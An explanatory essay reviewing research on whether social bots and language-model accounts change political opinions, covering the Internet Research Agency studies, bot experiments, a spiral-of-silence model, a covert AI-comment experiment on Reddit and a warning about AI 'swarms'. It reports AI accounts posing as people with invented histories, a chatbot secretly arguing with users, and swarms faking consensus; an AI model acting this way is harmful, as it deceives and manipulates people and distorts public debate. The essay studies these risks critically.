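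The best use of such evidence to test detectors comes from South Korea, where the intelligence service ran a secret campaign on Twitter before the 2012 presidential election. Later court proceedings made a list of the accounts public. In *Political Astroturfing on Twitter* (2020), Franziska Keller, David Schoch and colleagues compared these accounts with ordinary ones from the same period. Traces of coordination, such as posting the same text at the same time, distinguished the campaign accounts better than the features of single accounts that bot detectors use. By the usual measures of influence on Twitter, the campaign had little effect on political discussion there.

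Lists from courts and platforms contain very few false positives, but they are far from complete. Platforms remove the campaigns they notice and choose which of them to announce, and prosecutors pursue the ones that matter to their governments. Clumsy campaigns are probably easier to catch, so the small audiences of those caught don't prove that the ones still running are equally unsuccessful. Twitter's 0.74% covers only accounts that left a trace of Russia in its records, so it would not include an operator with an American phone number and a rented American server.

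## Do bots change what people think or how they vote?

A bot that posts thousands of times during an election may not change any votes. Suppose it posts that a candidate plans to cut pensions. The post may appear in a retired teacher's feed (exposure), and she may like or share it (engagement). It may change what she thinks of the candidate (opinion), and perhaps how she votes. But if she already supported an opposing party, she could share the post and still vote as she had intended.

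Most research on bots in elections counts posts and retweets, so it measures engagement at best. Even a large change in what people see may not change their opinions. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* describes an experiment during the 2020 US presidential election, in which researchers cut by about a third the content that 23,377 Facebook users saw from like-minded sources. These users then saw more from the other side and less uncivil language, but there was no detectable change in any of eight measures of their attitudes.

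### When researchers run the bots

Researchers who run their own bots know which accounts are bots and don't need a detector. Mønsted, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017), in *Evidence of Complex Contagion of Information in Social Media*, used 39 Twitter bots that students in Denmark had built to pass as people in the San Francisco area. The bots followed 100 to 200 strangers a day and unfollowed those who did not follow back. By late 2014 they had about 25,000 followers, many of whom followed several of the bots. The team regularly ran the bots through the detector BotOrNot to make sure it classified them as human.

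The bots then promoted eight new hashtags together. Most were harmless, such as #getyourflushot and #turkeyface, for pictures of celebrities' faces on turkeys, though one spread a rumour that the artist Banksy was in San Francisco. The researchers recorded which followers retweeted the hashtags and compared two explanations. In "simple contagion", every sighting of a hashtag has the same chance ρ of producing a retweet, so after k sightings the probability is

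P(retweet) = 1 − (1 − ρ)^k

If ρ is 2%, five sightings give a probability of about 10%, whether they come from one account or five. In "complex contagion", the probability depends on how many different accounts a person has seen using the hashtag, and rises steeply near a threshold.

Complex contagion fitted the data better. The researchers couldn't tell which tweets a follower had seen, but the result held for every probability of seeing a tweet that they tried. This supports Ferrara and colleagues' worry that ten bots can have an effect that one bot posting ten times can't.

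However, Mønsted and colleagues did not randomly assign how many bots each person followed. People who followed several had followed back several strangers, and such people may also be quicker to retweet. Some may have been bots themselves, although the team tried to remove the obvious ones. The experiment also measured only engagement, such as retweets of a turkey with a celebrity's face, so it cannot show whether the bots changed anyone's opinions.

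Munger (2016), in *Tweetment Effects on the Tweeted*, tried to change behaviour directly. He rebuked white men who had used a racist slur against other people on Twitter, using accounts that posed as either a white or a black man. He controlled these "bots" himself, so they were closer to sockpuppets. According to Atlanta Black Star, some had 500 to 550 followers and others only 10. Only rebukes from the supposed white man with many followers significantly reduced use of the slur. Munger estimated that the about 50 people who received those rebukes used it 186 fewer times in the following month.

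The effect depended on both the account and the person it rebuked. Macmillan Learning, a textbook publisher, reports on its teaching site that among people who were not anonymous, the popular white account had no effect and the black account with few followers increased the use of slurs, mostly in replies to that account. In a later experiment, reported in *Don't @ Me* (2021), Munger rebuked people for partisan abuse in October 2016 and found that moral appeals worked better than messages without them. Both experiments show that a stranger with an invented identity can affect what some people write, but neither shows that the racists became less racist or that the partisans reconsidered their votes.

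The best-known experiment on opinion, *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (Bail, Argyle and colleagues, 2018), used bots that were openly identified as bots. The researchers surveyed 1,652 Republicans and Democrats who used Twitter at least three times a week. They offered a random selection of these users $11 to follow a bot for a month, without saying what it would post. The bot retweeted 24 messages a day from politicians, media and campaigners on the other political side. Participants could earn up to $18 more by answering weekly questions about the tweets.

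The table gives the change in opinion on a seven-point scale, where a positive number means more conservative:

| Whose opinions changed | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone offered money to follow the bot | +0.12 | −0.02 |
| Those who followed it all month | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| Those who answered some of the questions correctly | +0.31 | −0.05 |
| Those who answered all of them correctly | +0.60 | −0.14 |

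Republicans moved away from the views they were reading. The changes among Democrats were too small to distinguish from chance. The lower rows of the table show larger effects mostly because they spread the effect in the top row over fewer people, so they are weak evidence that people who paid more attention changed more. For example, 121 of the 316 Republicans in the treatment group, or 38%, answered some of the questions correctly, and 0.12 divided by 0.38 is about 0.31. This calculation assumes that nobody else in the group was affected. For the 0.60 estimate, that means assuming no effect even on people who read the bot's tweets all month but got one question wrong, so the top row is the safest estimate to rely on.

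The backfire may not occur with covert bots, because people who meet one are not paid to read it. *Blocking of counter-partisan accounts drives political assortment on Twitter*, based on experiments in which partisan bots followed real users, found that people tend to block accounts from the other side. If the backfire did occur with covert bots, an operator who wanted to move Republicans to the left would do better to leave them alone, while one who wanted to divide the country might succeed by provoking them. The backfire may not be general either. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* mentions a two-month Facebook experiment in which news from the other side reduced people's hostility towards that side.

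*Incentivizing news consumption on social media platforms using large language models* reports an experiment that came closer to testing a covert bot in an ordinary feed. In early 2023, bots replied to Twitter users who had posted about subjects such as sport or entertainment. Each reply was partly written by a language model, linked to a news organisation and encouraged the user to follow it. People who got these replies followed slightly more news accounts, but most of the effects were small and confined to people already interested in politics.

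### Russia's Internet Research Agency

Researchers can't ethically release hostile bots on voters, so they study campaigns that others have run. The best data concern the Internet Research Agency (IRA), whose fake American accounts were run largely by paid employees. These studies therefore measure the effect of a covert campaign and provide less evidence about automation.

In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) combined a survey of 1,496 Americans with all of the roughly 1.2 billion posts made by the accounts those people followed on Twitter in the eight months before the 2016 election. They identified the agency's posts using a list of its accounts that Twitter had published. The survey company had asked respondents about their views in April and again just before the election, and afterwards asked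 how they had voted.

Eady and colleagues estimate that 32 million Americans could have seen at least one IRA tweet, but exposure was concentrated in a small group. Among the respondents, 1%, or about 15 people, accounted for 70% of all exposures, and 10% accounted for 98%. In the last month of the campaign, respondents' feeds contained on average about 4 IRA posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians, but the typical respondent's feed contained no IRA posts. These figures are potential exposures, because nobody knows which posts people actually saw.

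People who described themselves as strong Republicans had about nine times as many IRA posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents did. If the IRA aimed to elect Donald Trump, it was mostly reaching people who were going to vote for him anyway.

Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in people's positions on issues, in how far apart they thought the candidates were, or in their votes. Their best estimate is that exposure reduced Trump's vote by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from a loss of 1.15 points to a gain of 0.78.

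This makes a large effect unlikely, but it doesn't rule out one that could decide a very close state. Trump won Wisconsin by 0.77 points. A voter who switches from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two votes, so a net switch of 0.4% of voters would have been enough to change the result, and that is well inside the interval. A stronger argument against such an effect is that very few of the people who saw a lot of IRA posts were undecided voters or Democrats.

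The other main study is *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes* (Bail, Guay and colleagues, 2019). It reused the survey from the experiment that paid people to follow accounts, and checked which participants had interacted with any of the 4,256 IRA accounts on a list from Twitter. Interactions included liking or retweeting an IRA tweet, following an IRA account, and having a friend who mentioned one. About 19% of the 1,239 participants had interacted with IRA accounts at some point, and for them these interactions made up only 0.1% of their likes, mentions and retweets.

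Interacting with the IRA made no detectable difference to six measures, four of opinion and two of whom people followed. But the main comparison included only 44 people who first interacted with an IRA account in the month between the two surveys, with 1,106 people in the other group. A simple comparison of groups that size has a margin of error of about 0.3 standard deviations (a measure of how much people differ from each other). Political messages usually have much smaller effects than that, so the study would probably have missed an effect of typical size. A longer comparison, with 213 people who had interacted with the IRA, also found no detectable difference, but it covered only how liberal or conservative people considered themselves.

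The study dates from late 2017, after Twitter had suspended many of the accounts, and did not measure votes. *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* objects that any estimate of the effect is confounded because the people who saw the IRA's tweets were not a random group. It cites a working paper that found changes in how often people tweeted and in the mood of their tweets after IRA accounts contacted them. That finding is also only a correlation, and it concerns behaviour on Twitter rather than political opinion.

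Eady and colleagues suggest that the campaign's largest effect may have come from Americans' belief that it had worked, which gave them a reason to distrust the election. This is plausible because people tend to overestimate how common bots are. If it is true, news reports about the campaign would have added to that distrust.

### Did bots decide the votes of 2016?

The most striking claim that bots changed votes comes from the economists Yuriy Gorodnichenko, Tho Pham and Oleksandr Talavera. In *Social media, sentiment and public opinions* (2021), first circulated in 2018, they estimated that bots could have added 1.76 percentage points to the vote for leaving the European Union and 3.23 points to Trump's vote. They did not observe anyone changing their vote. The estimate depends on several steps:

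1. They sorted accounts into bots and humans. *Social Bots: Detection and Challenges* notes that they did this with rules of thumb rather than a trained detector.
2. They measured how much more humans tweeted for one side shortly after bots had done so.
3. They estimated what humans would have tweeted without the bots.
4. They converted the missing tweets into votes, using the relationship between what people in different areas tweeted and how those areas voted.

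The first step has the usual problem of false positives. If some accounts labeled as bots were very active human supporters, the second step partly measures people influencing other people. Bots and humans may also have been reacting to the same news, with the bots reacting faster.

The last step, from tweets to votes, is the weakest. Areas with more pro-Leave tweets had more Leave voters, but mainly because Leave voters write pro-Leave tweets. Estimating the bots' effect from this correlation requires assuming that an extra tweet prompted by a bot goes with as many extra votes as a tweet someone would have written anyway.

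The American figure is also hard to believe because only about 21% of American adults were on Twitter, according to the survey figure that Eady and colleagues use. If Twitter users voted at the same rate as everyone else, and bots affected only them, Trump's share among them would have had to rise by about 15 points to add 3.23 points nationally. Bots might have reached other voters through journalists or friends, but a national effect of 3.23 points would still be much larger than the effects of about 0.7 points that Eady and colleagues cite from experiments with campaign videos and Facebook advertisements.

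The British estimate is less implausible, but an effect of that size would not have changed the result. Leave won with 51.9% and would still have had just over half the vote without the 1.76 points. The economists concluded only that bots "could" have contributed to the outcomes. Their finding that humans tweeted more after bots did is worth taking seriously as evidence about engagement.

### How few bots could fake a majority?

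Bots might affect politics without persuading anyone, by making people think their opinion is unpopular. People who believe this may stop expressing their opinion, and others who share it then see less support for it and may fall silent too. Political scientists call this the "spiral of silence".

Björn Ross and colleagues simulated such a spiral in *Are social bots a real threat?* (2019). Each simulated person has one of two opinions and is connected to some of the others. A person becomes more confident if most of the contacts who speak up agree with them, and less confident if most disagree. People whose confidence is below a certain level say nothing. The bots always express the same opinion, however many people disagree.

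In a highly polarised network, bots making up 2–4% of the participants were enough to tip the visible opinion to their side in about two out of three cases. The effect depended on where the bots were in the network and how densely connected it was. If the two sides start out equal, each should win about half the time without bots, so the bots raised their side's chances from roughly one in two to two in three.

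This result comes from a model, not from measurements of social media. The simulated people keep their opinions and only decide whether to express them, so the model can't show how bots would affect a secret ballot. They also learn what others think only from their contacts. Real people read polls and talk to their families, and they may ignore or block a bot that never stops arguing. The model is useful because it shows that, under certain conditions, a small minority of bots could be enough to influence which opinions people express, so bots can't be dismissed just because there are few of them. Mønsted and colleagues' finding that people respond to the number of different sources gives some support to one of the model's assumptions.

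### A covert experiment on Reddit

Language models have revived the question of whether bots can persuade people, because a bot can now argue with one person at a time. The closest thing to a test of this took place on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to change it, and award a "delta" to anyone who succeeds.

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,000 AI-written comments on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView, where users award "deltas" to comments that change their minds. They didn't tell the forum's users. Some comments were tailored to the person being answered, using a language model's guesses about their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their past posts. In a draft summary, the researchers reported that tailored comments earned deltas 18% of the time, compared with 17% for untailored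 comments and about 3% for a typical human comment. Comments from a third version, trained to write like the forum's successful commenters, earned them 9% of the time.

This is better evidence about social bots than most persuasion experiments provide, because the accounts posed as people and nobody was paid to read their posts. But everyone who started a discussion had asked for counterarguments, and the forum rewards people for admitting that they have changed their minds. The human comparison may also be too easy to beat, since it includes people who quickly wrote a line or two. A delta records what someone said in public that day, so it doesn't show what they believed a month later. The researchers decided not to publish the study after the protests, so others can't easily check these points.

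The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025 and filed a complaint. The forum's users had not consented to take part, and its rules required people to disclose AI-written comments. The accounts had also invented personal histories, with one posing as a rape victim, another as a counsellor for trauma victims, and another as a black man opposed to the Black Lives Matter movement. People had responded with sympathy or trust to these made-up experiences. The researchers replied that they had checked each comment before posting it and that the subject was important enough to justify the deception. The university issued a formal warning to the lead researcher, and Reddit said it was considering legal action.

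The invented histories are a scientific problem as well as an ethical one. If a comment persuades readers because they think a rape victim wrote it, the experiment partly measures how persuasive false testimony is, and humans can give false testimony too.

### One point or twenty-one?

Most other studies of persuasion by language models pay people to talk to a chatbot about politics. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in two such experiments, with 19,145 people, that chatbots were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) notes that most of this research looks at attitude change "under enforced exposure". But a message can persuade only people who both receive and accept it, and *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion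 Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) accounts for both steps in its estimates. If a conversation moved opinion by 20 points but only one voter in a hundred had it, opinion overall would move by 0.2 points.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured both steps. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters, who used it for ordinary tasks for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot secretly argued with some of them about universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It argued against each user's position and raised the subject only when it fit naturally into the conversation. Other participants used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end some of them had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

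| Measure | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in opinion, on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The 1-point estimate is not distinguishable from zero, since its margin of error runs from −1.6 to 3.7. The 0.034 estimate is based on three questions instead of one and is barely statistically significant.

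One reason for the difference is that people rarely gave the chatbot a chance to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had heard anything about it. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics, but 40% still never encountered the subject. Lack of exposure wasn't the whole explanation, because the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations even among people the chatbot did argue with. A passing remark is probably much weaker than a sustained argument, and the covert conversations typically had 54 words in sentences that named basic income, compared with 212 in the open one.

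Participants in the covert group were slightly more likely to say the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues acknowledge that a company could train a model to be more persuasive instead of just instructing it, and that participants knew they were in a study.

Neither figure can be applied directly to bots on social media. People choose to talk to a chatbot, ask it for help and usually read its answers, whereas a bot in a feed is one account among hundreds and most people scroll past it. The 21 points are therefore probably far too high for such a bot. The 1 point could be too high for the same reason, or too low, because a bot can join discussions that are already about politics without waiting for someone to mention the economy. It can also pose as a neighbour or a fellow party member, and an operator can have fifty bots agree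 with each other. Velez and colleagues tested one chatbot that everyone knew was a chatbot, so their experiment did not measure the effect of a group of bots posing as people.

### The warning about swarms

In January 2026, 22 researchers warned about false crowds in the journal *Science*. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes "swarms" of AI-controlled accounts that keep their identities and memories over time, pursue a common aim in different words, and adapt to people's reactions with little human supervision. The researchers include Menczer, one of Botometer's makers, and Andrea Baronchelli, who said in City St George's' *AI swarms could fake public consensus* that the danger is shifting from persuasion to "the manipulation of perceived social norms". This is the mechanism Ross and colleagues simulated, but with bots that are much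 harder to recognise.

Schroeder and colleagues accept that the IRA's tweets in 2016 had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They think this is partly because campaigns run by people are expensive and slow, which AI could change. A swarm of AI accounts could test thousands of messages, keep the ones that work and tailor them to each community. It could also stay active in a community for years.

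The IRA's main problem was that its tweets mostly reached strong Republicans, and cheaper, better posts would not have solved it. A swarm would have to reach people who disagree or haven't decided, and get them to pay attention. Schroeder and colleagues argue that it could do this by mapping social networks and joining vulnerable communities. That may be right, but the agents run by the Israeli company IntelEye could already open accounts and coordinate their messages, and they had little success increasing engagement.

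The article describes the harms as "conditional claims that may materialize", depending partly on how platforms recommend and moderate posts. Its evidence that language models change deep-seated beliefs comes from laboratory settings, and Velez and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that such effects carry over to everyday life. But their chatbot argued alone, so the results are much more relevant to the persuasiveness of a swarm's arguments than to its ability to fake a consensus.

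Schroeder and colleagues propose releasing simulated swarms into artificial networks to find out how persuasive they can be. This would show how simulated people respond, which depends on the researchers' assumptions about real people. The direct test would be to release a covert swarm on real voters and measure their opinions and votes. Bail and colleagues ruled out a much simpler version, with fake Russian-style trolls, as "highly unethical". After the Zurich experiment, few universities are likely to approve such a test.
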